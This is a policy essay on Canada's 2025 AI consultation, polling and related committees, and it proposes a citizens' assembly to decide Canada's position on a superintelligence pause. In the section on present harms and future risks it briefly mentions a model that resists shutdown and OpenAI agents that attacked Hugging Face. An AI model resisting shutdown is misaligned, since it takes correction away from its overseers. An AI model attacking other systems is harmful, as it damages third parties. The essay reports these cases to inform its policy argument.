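The federal government has held one large public consultation on AI since 2025. It wanted advice on an industrial strategy and did not ask about superintelligence. Polls show that most Canadians are worried about AI and want governments to regulate it, but pollsters have mostly asked about products and jobs.

### The 30-day consultation

AI minister Evan Solomon held an online consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organizations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) by ISED, the federal industry department. ISED calls the consultation the largest in its history.

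Fourteen of the questions were about research, adoption, commercialization and the growth of Canadian AI companies. One asked what support would make those companies "own the podium". Safety and public trust together got three questions, and skills, infrastructure and security got three each.

None of the 26 questions mentioned AGI or superintelligence, or asked whether anyone should build more capable AI. A worried participant could have raised these subjects under a question about "emerging security risks", but they don't appear in ISED's summary of the answers. ISED has published the raw answers, so anyone could count how many people brought up superintelligence unprompted, though the count would not show what the other participants thought.

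The answers also don't represent the country, because people chose whether to take part. About 83 per cent answered as individuals. Of the roughly 3,100 who gave their age, 5 per cent were 65 or older and only four people were under 18. Of the similar number who gave a location, 7.6 per cent were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

### How ISED analysed the answers

ISED used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and staff checked the results. The department reported that the sorting was at least 90 per cent accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 6,500 answers would be under the wrong theme. That would barely affect a theme that thousands of people raised, but it could hide a rare one. All four companies had a commercial interest in the strategy, though nobody has shown that this biased the results.

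The summary omits how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* searched the raw answers for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. A keyword search can't distinguish someone who wants stronger ethics rules from someone who thinks such rules hold Canada back. But the results suggest that participants thought of harms about as often as economic benefits, even though few questions concerned harms.

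### The task force

Solomon also appointed an expert task force, whose 28 members submitted 32 reports. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that its membership was "skewed towards industry voices", CKOM reported. The task force initially had no Black members. Solomon's department added a law student, Doyin Adeyemi, after Black scholars protested, Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*.

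Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, was one of the four task force members assigned to safety and trust. She urged the government to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*.

A few recommendations came close to addressing frontier AI. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted "red lines" against deploying AI when the risk is too severe and poorly understood. Shelly Bruce of the Centre for International Governance Innovation proposed that Canada host the next major meeting on AI safety and security. The ideas BetaKit listed from Sam Ramadori of LawZero are mostly about pooling resources with other middle powers and investing in Canadian companies.

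ISED used AI to help summarise these reports too. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) used two other AI tools to summarise the same 32 reports, and concluded that the government had understated disagreements, especially about regulation. This method could also introduce errors, but a BetaKit reporter who read all 348 pages found conflicting advice as well. Adeyemi, for example, wanted "no go areas" for high-risk AI, as in the EU's AI Act, while Daniel Debow of the business group Build Canada wanted light rules and no revival of the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

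### Objections and the government's defence

In October 2025, more than 160 organizations and experts refused to take part in the government's consultation on AI strategy. In their open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, they called the survey questions leading and too focused on business. They asked the government to rewrite the survey, appoint a more representative task force and extend the deadline to 2 February 2026. Scassa argued that short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

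Solomon defended the process before the House of Commons ethics committee, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He said AI had helped his department do in eight days what might have taken eight months, that people had reviewed the results, and that anyone could read the answers. He also said that he and his staff had read the task force reports, and he promised further consultations.

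Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, pointed out that ISED had accepted anonymous answers, so people could have used AI to flood the consultation. Solomon didn't explain how ISED had ruled this out. Thériault also asked Solomon how many of the 160 critics he had met, and Solomon said he did not know who they were.

Publishing the raw answers improved openness and allowed BetaKit to check the summary. The argument about speed is weaker. Solomon had planned to release the strategy by the end of 2025, but Carney launched it in June 2026. Even with the extension the critics wanted, the consultation would have closed four months before the launch. Solomon could not have known in October that the launch would be delayed, but the short deadline excluded people and did not produce an early strategy.

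### The People's Consultation

The critics held their own consultation from 21 January to 23 March 2026. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* invited the public to say whether and how Canada should adopt AI. The organizers received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*, and sent them to Carney, Solomon and industry minister Mélanie Joly on 30 March.

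According to *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (Marita, 2026), twelve submissions came from small group discussions. Marita, who belonged to one of the groups, looked through some of the others and found that many raised regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright.

The People's Consultation was far too small to represent Canadians, and its organizers had already taken a position against the government's approach. But its group discussions let participants hear one another before they answered, which ISED's online form did not.

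### What reached AI for All

Several proposals from the consultation resemble parts of the AI for All strategy. Participants wanted certification for trustworthy AI and more capital for Canadian companies, and the strategy provides for both. Many also wanted AI education. The government plans to train one million students and more than 3,000 educators, according to OpenCanada's *The Human Dimension of Canada's AI Strategy*.

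Demands for tough rules had less effect. ISED's summary reports that many participants wanted strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Its conclusion mentions strict liability laws for security, but for public trust it recommends certification, audits and literacy programs. Scassa called this a "rather convenient consensus", because the government was probably heading that way already. Some of the advice may have influenced Bill C-34, which includes duties for AI chatbots. Adeyemi and Taylor Owen, another task force member, had both recommended new legal duties for AI chatbots or platforms.

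Nobody outside government can tell which policies changed because of public input. ISED could have made this clear by publishing a draft strategy before the consultation and explaining each later revision.

### What Canadians tell pollsters

Pollsters usually survey a sample chosen to resemble the population, so their results are a better guide to national opinion than a consultation that anyone can join. The table gives the main findings on regulation and risk. CTV News reported Leger's 2025 poll, and CFJC Today's *Most Canadians want social media, AI chatbot ban for kids under 16* (2026) reported Leger's 2026 poll. The Angus Reid figures come from Western Standard and Wealth Professional's *Canadians back tougher AI oversight but doubt governments can keep pace*.

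| Pollster | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leger | 22–25 August 2025, 1,518 people online | Governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use | 85% agree |
| Angus Reid | 7–11 May 2026, 1,803 adults | Heavy regulation, even if progress is slower | 68% in favour |
| Angus Reid | Same poll | Whether any government can keep up with AI | 74% doubt it |
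| Angus Reid | Same poll | Whether to proceed cautiously with AI | 70% want caution |
| Leger | Published 7 May 2026 | Restricting AI chatbots for children under 16 | 69% in favour |

Ipsos found in 2026 that AI made 67 per cent of Canadians nervous and 26 per cent excited. The Equity quoted these figures in June, along with a finding in AI for All that half of Canadians consider AI a threat to humanity. It gave no sample size or exact question wording for either finding. In earlier editions of its survey, Ipsos asked people whether "products and services" using AI made them nervous, and asked about excitement separately. Respondents could therefore count as nervous because they disliked a product such as a bank's chatbot, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

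The finding about a threat to humanity is closer to the fears of people like Bengio, but the phrase is vague. One person might be thinking of extinction and another of mass unemployment or the decline of human art. *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres* (LeBrun, 2026) reports a more recent poll that is similarly vague, in which Canadians named AI as one of the greatest threats to Canada.

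None of the published results above concerns banning superintelligence or pausing its development, and no prominent Canadian poll seems to have covered either. Most of the polls above predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the danger from AI front-page news. By the middle of that month, The Canadian Press had published an explainer, *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

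### How wording changes the answer

Leger found 85 per cent support for regulating AI and Angus Reid found 68 per cent, but their questions differed. Leger asked about regulation to make AI safe and ethical, a goal almost anyone can agree with, and didn't mention a drawback. Angus Reid asked about heavy regulation and reminded people that it might slow progress. The polls were also nine months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole 17-point difference.

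Answers can also vary between questions in the same poll, so supporters and opponents of data centres could each quote it accurately and give opposite impressions. The Angus Reid Institute (2026) found that 67 per cent of Canadians thought data centres would harm energy supplies and the environment, and only 29 per cent thought they would be good for local businesses and economies. On whether they would help Canada compete in AI, 38 per cent thought they would and 42 per cent were unsure.

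If 68 per cent want heavy regulation and 74 per cent doubt that any government can keep up, at least 42 per cent must hold both views. They might support a superintelligence treaty in principle but expect it to fail.

A poll on superintelligence would be especially sensitive to wording. If a pollster asked whether governments should ban AI that could escape human control, a large majority would probably say yes. Far fewer might agree that Canada should stop its own research while the United States and China continue. Under the treaties that have been drafted, many countries would stop together and give up some of AI's benefits, which neither question describes. A fair question would have to say who would stop, for how long and what they would give up. Few people could weigh all that during a short survey, so it would also have to let them answer that they don't know.

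### Parliamentary committees

Parliament has discussed advanced AI more directly than the consultation did. The Commons ethics committee heard Connor Leahy argue for an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, and more than 40 parliamentarians now support negotiating a prohibition. Committees can also question ministers in public, although Thériault said the ethics committee had asked Solomon ten times before he appeared.

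Other committees have concentrated on AI already in use. The Commons heritage committee studied AI and the creative industries while the 2025 consultation was under way, and heard a broader range of perspectives, according to Geist (2025). The Senate human rights committee studied AI's effects on rights and economic security between February and May 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, called the overall effect on jobs inconclusive, but warned that AI may reduce entry-level work for young people and deepen existing inequalities. It also raised concerns about workplace surveillance and the lack of ways to hold anyone accountable.

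At the Commons science committee, one MP asked whether anyone involved in the consultation had suggested mandatory parliamentary reviews of future AI laws, according to openparliament.ca. Such reviews would be useful for frontier AI because a legal threshold based on training compute can become outdated within a few years.

Unlike polls, committees have time to hear from experts who disagree. But MPs and senators choose the witnesses, and the government can reject a committee's recommendations. Most witnesses represent an organization or have special expertise, so committees learn little about what other Canadians would accept.

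### Teaching people about AI and asking them to decide

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Solomon launched an initiative in Edmonton to improve Canadians' AI literacy, as Karadeglija reported. AI for All cites a ranking that puts Canada 44th of 47 countries in AI training and literacy, and 42nd in trust. Better AI literacy helps people spot deepfakes and chatbots' mistakes.

The government also hopes that literacy will increase trust, but it might not. Bengio and Coxon understand AI far better than most people and are much more worried about it. The Equity called it "condescending" for Ottawa to blame distrust on unfamiliarity with AI when the government has not shown that it will set firm limits on AI companies. A literacy course could explain the arguments for and against a pause, but it would not give participants a say in whether Canada supports one.

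AIGS Canada had asked for nationwide consultations on AGI. The Dais, a Toronto policy institute, recommended in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* that public participation become a permanent part of the government's AI strategy. It noted that the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had drawn similar complaints about a lack of consultation in 2022. In October 2026 the government set up an advisory National Council on Artificial Intelligence with members from research, business and government. OpenCanada questioned how the people affected by automated decisions would influence the council's work.

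### Present harms and future risks

Many of the consultation's critics would also have been unhappy with a question about superintelligence. Their open letter listed harms they considered well documented, including discrimination, sexual deepfakes, surveillance, and suicides linked to chatbots, but it did not include loss of control over a superintelligence.

There is a good case for putting present harms first. Their victims can describe what happened, and Canada can often prevent a repeat with its own laws. Parliament also has limited time, and a government that promises to work on a distant global treaty may use that promise as an excuse not to regulate AI companies now.

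The main reply is that many present harms can be reduced after they appear, while a loss of control might be permanent. Some measures would help with both problems. A duty to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that resists shutdown, and both kinds of report need a regulator with the power to investigate.

The two groups may agree on more than their arguments suggest. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that signed the open letter, warns against accepting real harms in exchange for "speculative future benefits". It also wants to slow AI development, or pause adoption, until there is conclusive evidence that a system is safe and effective in a given setting. Many people who fear superintelligence would also support slower development.

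The think tank is more sceptical of the technology itself and describes language models as "inherently unintelligent". Even if that is true, it doesn't make the models safe, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done the same damage whether or not they understood what they were doing.

The groups are more likely to disagree about money and legal scope. Money that the Canadian AI Safety Institute spends on deepfakes is not available for studying loss of control, and Bill C-34 would cover chatbots but not unreleased models. If Ottawa asked the public only about AI in general, it could use the answers to justify either choice.

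## A citizens' assembly on superintelligence

Organizers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery to resemble the population. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts who disagree, discuss what they have heard and vote on recommendations. Most people have never had a reason to study superintelligence, and an assembly gives them more time to consider it than the few minutes they would spend on a poll question. The federal government has never held a citizens' assembly on AI.

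### How an assembly works

Assemblies differ in detail, but most follow the same six steps:

1. A government or parliament sets the question. It has to be open enough for members to give an unwelcome answer, and narrow enough for them to finish.
2. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who accept. They stratify this second draw, which means using quotas for such things as age, sex, region and education. Without quotas, people with degrees and free time would take most of the seats.
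3. Members study briefing papers and question witnesses. People from opposing sides should approve this material beforehand, because newcomers to a subject can't easily tell what is missing.
4. Trained facilitators lead discussions in groups of about six to eight, so that confident speakers don't dominate and members have to give reasons to people unlike themselves.
5. Members draft recommendations, amend them and vote. A published count shows how many disagreed.
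6. The government answers each recommendation by a set date and explains any refusal. Otherwise ministers can quote the parts they like and forget the rest.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes the aim of a citizens' assembly as showing what the whole public would think under good conditions. It argues that a good stratified sample is likely to be more representative than a referendum with low turnout. But after weeks of learning, the members no longer think like everyone else, so the rest of the country has to be willing to trust them.

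### The electoral reform assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario

In 2004 British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly whether the province needed a new voting system, and promised a referendum on any change it proposed. Organizers drew one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts. The draw produced no Indigenous members, so they added two, bringing the assembly to 160 members plus a chair. The work took most of the year, included 50 public hearings and cost about $5.5 million, or $34,000 per member.

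Most members arrived knowing little about voting systems. By October they preferred the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in larger districts, to the main alternative by 123 to 31. They then recommended it by 146 to 7.

The government required the proposal to win 60 per cent of the referendum vote and a majority in 60 per cent of the districts. In May 2005 it carried 77 districts but won 57.7 per cent of the vote, so it narrowly failed. Researchers who surveyed voters found that knowing about the assembly made people more likely to support its proposal, partly because they trusted members who were like themselves. Four years later the province voted on the same system again, and support fell to 39 per cent.

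Ontario copied the method in 2006 with 103 members, one from each district, and a chair. After eight months, the assembly voted 94 to 8 for a system combining local seats with party lists. Many voters had heard little about the proposal or the people behind it, and only 37 per cent supported it in the October 2007 referendum.

Neither province has changed its voting system since. Both assemblies reached near agreement on a technical subject, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assembly on AI, but this did not by itself produce agreement among the public. British Columbia's first referendum also shows that a government can decide in advance whether an assembly's proposal succeeds by setting the threshold for passing it.

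### Canadian assemblies on online speech and AI

Between 2020 and 2022, the Public Policy Forum, an Ottawa think tank, sponsored three national assemblies on democratic expression. They considered how Canada should reduce harm on social media without suppressing free speech. The first had 42 members, who met by video because of the pandemic. The assemblies favoured an independent regulator for online platforms, and the government proposed one in its 2024 online harms bill. Expert panels had recommended much the same, so it is hard to tell how much the assemblies influenced the bill. Like AIDA, the bill died in January 2025.

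A newer assembly dealt with AI directly. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23, chosen by lottery (*Gen(Z)AI*, 2026). Groups met in Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Halifax to discuss chatbots, misinformation, privacy and age checks. Each forum had one day of online learning and two days of in-person discussion.

The participants wanted a new independent federal body with the power to enforce AI safety standards, evaluate systems and audit algorithms, powers that CAISI lacks. They also wanted companies to report user-flagged harms to a body able to act on them.

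Superintelligence was not on the agenda. Hayes and colleagues argue that debates about catastrophic risk have drawn policymakers' attention away from systems already in use. The forums required 90 per cent agreement on each recommendation. That rule ensures strong support for whatever passes, but in an assembly of 150 it would let 16 people block a proposal that everyone else wanted. On a subject as divisive as a pause in AI development, members would probably agree on only the vaguest proposals.

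The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *All Projects* page claims that the participants' consensus "impacted Canada's legislative and regulatory approaches to AI". Bill C-34's chatbot duties resemble what participants asked for, but the bill also sets an age limit for social media, and participants in Halifax had warned that such restrictions could push young people onto more dangerous sites.

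### Belgium's 2024 panel

Belgium is the closest precedent for connecting an assembly to diplomacy, because its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organized the country's citizens' panel on AI. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU at the time and wanted citizens' views on how AI should develop in Europe.

The ministry sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 acceptances, about 7 per cent, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). It drew 60 people by lot to meet over three weekends, paid them €320 each, and covered child care and hotels for those living far away. Only three members dropped out. Despite this support, only two members, or 3 per cent, had no education beyond primary school, below the organizers' target of 5 per cent.

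In one of its nine messages, the panel called for global agreements on AI, with the EU taking the lead. Members pointed to the landmine treaty as a model, since willing countries could start and others could join later. They also worried that such agreements might slow Europe down and help its rivals.

Participants' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. This is the opposite of what advocates of a pause sometimes assume will happen when people learn more about AI.

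The organizers may have contributed to that. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel and report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that its organizers changed the choice of experts for the last weekend because they thought members had become too negative. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consulting and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The panel's questions presupposed that AI would keep developing, so members had little opportunity to ask whether it should.

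Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", or using a panel to make an existing policy look democratic. They were looking for signs of it, and members did approve the final text almost unanimously. But a change of witnesses partway through is a serious fault, and it makes the shift in attitudes hard to interpret. The panel also had no clear effect on policy. Its organizers had asked for a broad vision to inspire European leaders, so nobody had to accept or reject a specific proposal.

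### Switzerland, Stanford and the EU

In November 2025, French-speaking Switzerland held an assembly of 40 people over four days. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that of 7,000 people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend. Those 177 were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organizers partly corrected this in the final draw by balancing education and political views as well as age and sex.

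Members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs. None dealt with superintelligence, although 63 per cent of the people who answered the questionnaire had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. As in Belgium, members ended with a more favourable view of AI.

Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The main lecturer, however, came from the EPFL AI Center, which organized the assembly, and one proposal asked for secure funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. That proposal may be sensible, but participants' trust in the organizers doesn't prove that the evidence was balanced.

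Researchers at Stanford use a related method, deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people answers the same questions before and after a discussion. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The poll also had control groups, which Belgium's panel lacked. If participants' opinions change but those of similar people who did not take part stay the same, the discussions are the likely reason.

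A month later the lab ran a poll on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Companies including Cohere, Meta and Microsoft took part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if a person had to approve each final action. Cohere's Joelle Pineau said the results confirmed the company's existing priorities. The poll is the most direct route from public deliberation to a developer, though none of the companies publicly promised to change a product.

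The most recent of these exercises ended in November 2026, when about 150 EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, a subject that included AI. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes a case book of more than 80 public participation projects on AI over five years. Canada would have plenty of experience to draw on, but the assemblies described here barely address the hardest question.

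### The question for Canadians

Tessari L'Allié argues that Canada's stability and education make it well suited to piloting public consultations on AGI, a subject that the 2025 federal consultation left out. An assembly could consider a single question: "What should Canada ask other countries to do about superintelligence?" Members could answer that Canada should ask for nothing.

The question has three parts: whether to seek a pause, on what conditions development should proceed, and how countries should share the benefits. Members should vote on the situations that negotiators are likely to face, because a yes-or-no vote on each part would give diplomats very little guidance.

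| Question for the ballot | What Canadian negotiators would learn |
|---|---|
| Should Canada seek a pause if the United States and China would both join? | Whether informed Canadians want a pause at all |
| Should Canada join a treaty before either of them does? | Whether to work on a middle-power coalition or wait |
| Should foreign inspectors be allowed into Canadian data centres? | What Canada can offer in return |
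| What evidence should end a pause, and who should judge it? | Which exit terms to propose |
| If development continues, what should Canada ask for first: early access to models, a share of the profits or a vote on safety rules? | Which benefits to give up last |

Members could recommend the protections that Canada should have in place before it signs a treaty, such as a fund for the industries that tariffs are most likely to hurt, rather than say how many tariffs Canadians would tolerate for the sake of the treaty. If the assembly published an answer to that question, Washington would learn how much pressure it needed to apply.

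### Members, languages and length

An assembly of 150 members would be large enough to include views held by small minorities. A view held by one Canadian in ten would have about 15 supporters, compared with four in a group the size of the Swiss one. Seats could follow population, with a small adjustment for the North: 57 for Ontario, 32 for Quebec, 20 for British Columbia, 18 for Alberta, 10 for Manitoba and Saskatchewan together, 10 for the Atlantic provinces and one for each territory.

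Indigenous people make up about 5 per cent of the population, so an ordinary draw for 150 seats would produce seven or eight Indigenous members. About three times in four, it would produce no Inuit. Reserving 12 seats, with places for First Nations, Inuit and Métis members, would prevent a repeat of British Columbia's first draw. Ottawa would still have to deal separately with Indigenous governments, because members chosen by lottery would speak only for themselves and couldn't represent those governments' treaty rights.

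About one Canadian in five speaks mainly French. Members should be able to use either official language throughout, with interpreters in mixed groups and some discussions entirely in French. The assembly would also need to provide interpreters for Inuktitut and other Indigenous languages on request.

People who already fear or love AI may be the most likely to volunteer. The invitation could therefore include a few questions about AI, and the organizers could select members so that their answers as a group match those of a national poll. If the organizers sent 30,000 letters, they would get about 760 volunteers at the Swiss acceptance rate, or five for each seat, and almost three times as many at the Belgian rate.

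Five weekends over four months would be enough, three in person and two online. Recruitment would take another two months and finishing the report one more, for a total of seven. If Ottawa announced the assembly in January 2027, Carney would have the results by August, during Britain's G20 presidency.

The budget below uses assumed prices. It comes to $30,000 per member, close to what British Columbia spent in 2004 before inflation.

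| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for 150 members, 10 days at $250 a day | $375,000 |
| Travel, hotels and meals, three weekends at $1,500 per member | $675,000 |
| Child care, equipment and other support | $150,000 |
| Letters, follow-up calls and the lottery | $200,000 |
| Facilitators and interpreters | $1,000,000 |
| Venues and broadcasting | $600,000 |
| Staff, briefing material and public hearings | $1,000,000 |
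| Surveys, a control group and outside evaluation | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,500,000** |

That is 3 per cent of what Ottawa has promised LawZero.

### Who should run it

ISED would be a poor choice to run the assembly, because its main task in AI is to increase adoption. Parliament could instead appoint an independent chair whom all the parties accept, and a small evidence committee whose members disagree. The committee might include Yoshua Bengio, Aidan Gomez, a supporter of a ban, a researcher who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and a former trade negotiator. Each could choose some of the witnesses, and none could remove anyone else's. The committee would settle the list before the first weekend. Assembly members could ask for more witnesses, but the organizers could not drop any.

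Belgium's organizers deliberately left out explanations of how AI works. That would be a mistake for a Canadian assembly, because members can't judge a proposed pause without knowing why tests can fail or what inspectors can see.

Foreign ministry officials should attend the assembly to answer questions about what other governments might accept. They shouldn't write the briefing papers, since they would have to defend the government's current position. After the assembly reported, the Prime Minister would have 90 days to answer each recommendation in the House of Commons, and a committee could question him on any he rejected.

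### From a verdict to Canada's negotiating position

A vote by 150 Canadians would not oblige OpenAI or Google to do anything. Patel and Wilson (2025) argue in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the power to shape AI lies at the global level, out of reach of national decisions. The vote would have to influence developers through other governments or the developers' customers.

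A citizens' assembly could, first, change what Carney is willing to ask for. So far he has agreed only to explore an international institution. If three-quarters of the assembly supported a pause after hearing the best case against it, he could propose one with less fear of looking extreme. Parliament could strengthen the assembly's influence by passing a motion that turned its recommendations into negotiating instructions.

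Negotiators sometimes get better terms by showing that voters at home won't accept less. This works only if the other side needs their agreement, and the United States can build superintelligence without Canada's. The assembly's verdict would matter more to Norway or Japan. Before joining a treaty that might bring American retaliation, their governments would want to know that Canada would not drop out after its next election.

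An assembly can't guarantee that, but it can make a reversal more awkward. Party leaders could promise in advance to respect the process, which would make it harder for a new prime minister to dismiss the result as a predecessor's project. British Columbia's experience suggests that public support fades when people forget where a proposal came from. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI for Britain. Canada could get much of the benefit by recalling its assembly's members each year to review what the government had done and what had changed in AI.

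Other countries might also copy the process. Within two years of British Columbia's assembly, Ontario and the Netherlands had set up their own assemblies on electoral reform, though the Dutch government rejected the result. Britain would be a natural country to follow Canada on AI. In September 2026, a committee of its Parliament recommended prohibitions covering the development of AGI and superintelligence, with the details to come after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). The US government would find it harder to dismiss similar verdicts from several countries as a Canadian trade tactic.

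In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva create "docking points", where governments would consider evidence from public deliberations. Others want a single global assembly. A coalition formed at the 2025 Paris summit planned to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders. A global assembly would have a better claim than a Canadian one to speak for everyone at risk, but no government would have a duty to answer it, whereas Canada's government would have a duty to answer a Canadian assembly.

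Government purchasing could give an assembly more direct influence over developers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a US council of 100 randomly chosen citizens who would select three "constitutions", the documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three to win federal contracts for it. The American government is a large enough customer for this to work, but the Canadian government probably isn't. It could still ask Cohere to be the first company to train a model on a constitution chosen by the assembly.

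### When the experts disagree

AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is near and how dangerous it would be, and ten days of lectures won't qualify 150 people to settle either question. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would leave technical diagnosis to specialists. Assemblies are better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and later judging whether officials respected those limits.

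A ballot can separate the question of how much risk is acceptable from the question of how large the risk is. Members could say whether they would support a pause if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten, one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or one in a million. If 80 per cent said yes at one in a hundred but only 35 per cent at one in ten thousand, the government would know roughly where most members draw the line, without anyone having decided which expert is right. It would still have to judge whether the real risk is above that line, and Gomez would say that nobody can. But a minister who refused to act would have to argue that the risk was below the line, which is a more useful debate than whether to take all risks seriously.

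Seven months is also a long time in AI, and the main danger is that Ottawa would use the assembly as a reason to wait. Canada could still draft an incident-reporting law and continue talks on the technology stability board while the assembly met, because both would be useful whatever members decided. The assembly could also help the government act faster later. For instance, if members had already agreed on when the government could order a data centre to shut down, ministers would not have to start that debate during an emergency.

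A government can still ignore the result. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. A deadline for replying wouldn't have stopped him, though it would have forced him to explain each decision. A government is more likely to ignore an assembly on superintelligence that asks for something difficult, such as a pause. Carney should therefore call one only if he is prepared to hear a recommendation for or against a pause. The Belgian and Swiss results suggest that supporters of a pause could lose.

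### A royal commission or a referendum

Canada has traditionally studied hard questions through royal commissions, which are formal inquiries led by a few appointed experts or public figures. A commission can summon witnesses and demand documents, which a citizens' assembly normally can't. It could question Cohere's executives under oath, but it couldn't compel an executive in San Francisco to appear.

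One of two relevant past commissions, led by the former Liberal finance minister Donald Macdonald, recommended free trade with the United States in 1985. Brian Mulroney's Conservative government opened negotiations soon afterwards, even though a Liberal government had appointed the commission. This is better evidence than any assembly has yet provided that a domestic inquiry can change what Canada asks for abroad.

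The other commission studied new reproductive technologies. It began in 1989, lost four commissioners in a public quarrel, cost about $28 million and reported in 1993. Parliament banned human cloning in 2004. The ban came before anyone had cloned a person, but a 15-year process would be far too slow for superintelligence.

A commission also can't show what ordinary Canadians would accept. But a small one could spend its first three months collecting evidence, under oath where necessary, and then give it to the assembly.

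A referendum would let every voter take part, which answers the reasonable objection that millions of people never agreed to let the 150 members of an assembly decide for them. But the federal Referendum Act covers only constitutional questions, so Parliament would need to pass a new law first, and a national vote could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A ballot question would also be too short to set out the conditions that would make a pause worthwhile.

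Canada's first national referendum, in 1898, was also about a prohibition, that of alcohol. Just over half of those who voted supported it, but turnout was only 44 per cent and Quebec was overwhelmingly opposed. Prime Minister Wilfrid Laurier considered this mandate too weak and did nothing. A narrow and regionally divided vote on superintelligence would give Carney a similarly weak mandate, and foreign governments would know that.

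Ireland has successfully combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalizing the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee studied the proposals, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change. Canada could follow the same steps but end with a free vote in Parliament, which would be quicker than a referendum and would require MPs to take a public position on the assembly's conditions. The vote would also give Canadian diplomats a mandate they could show to other governments.
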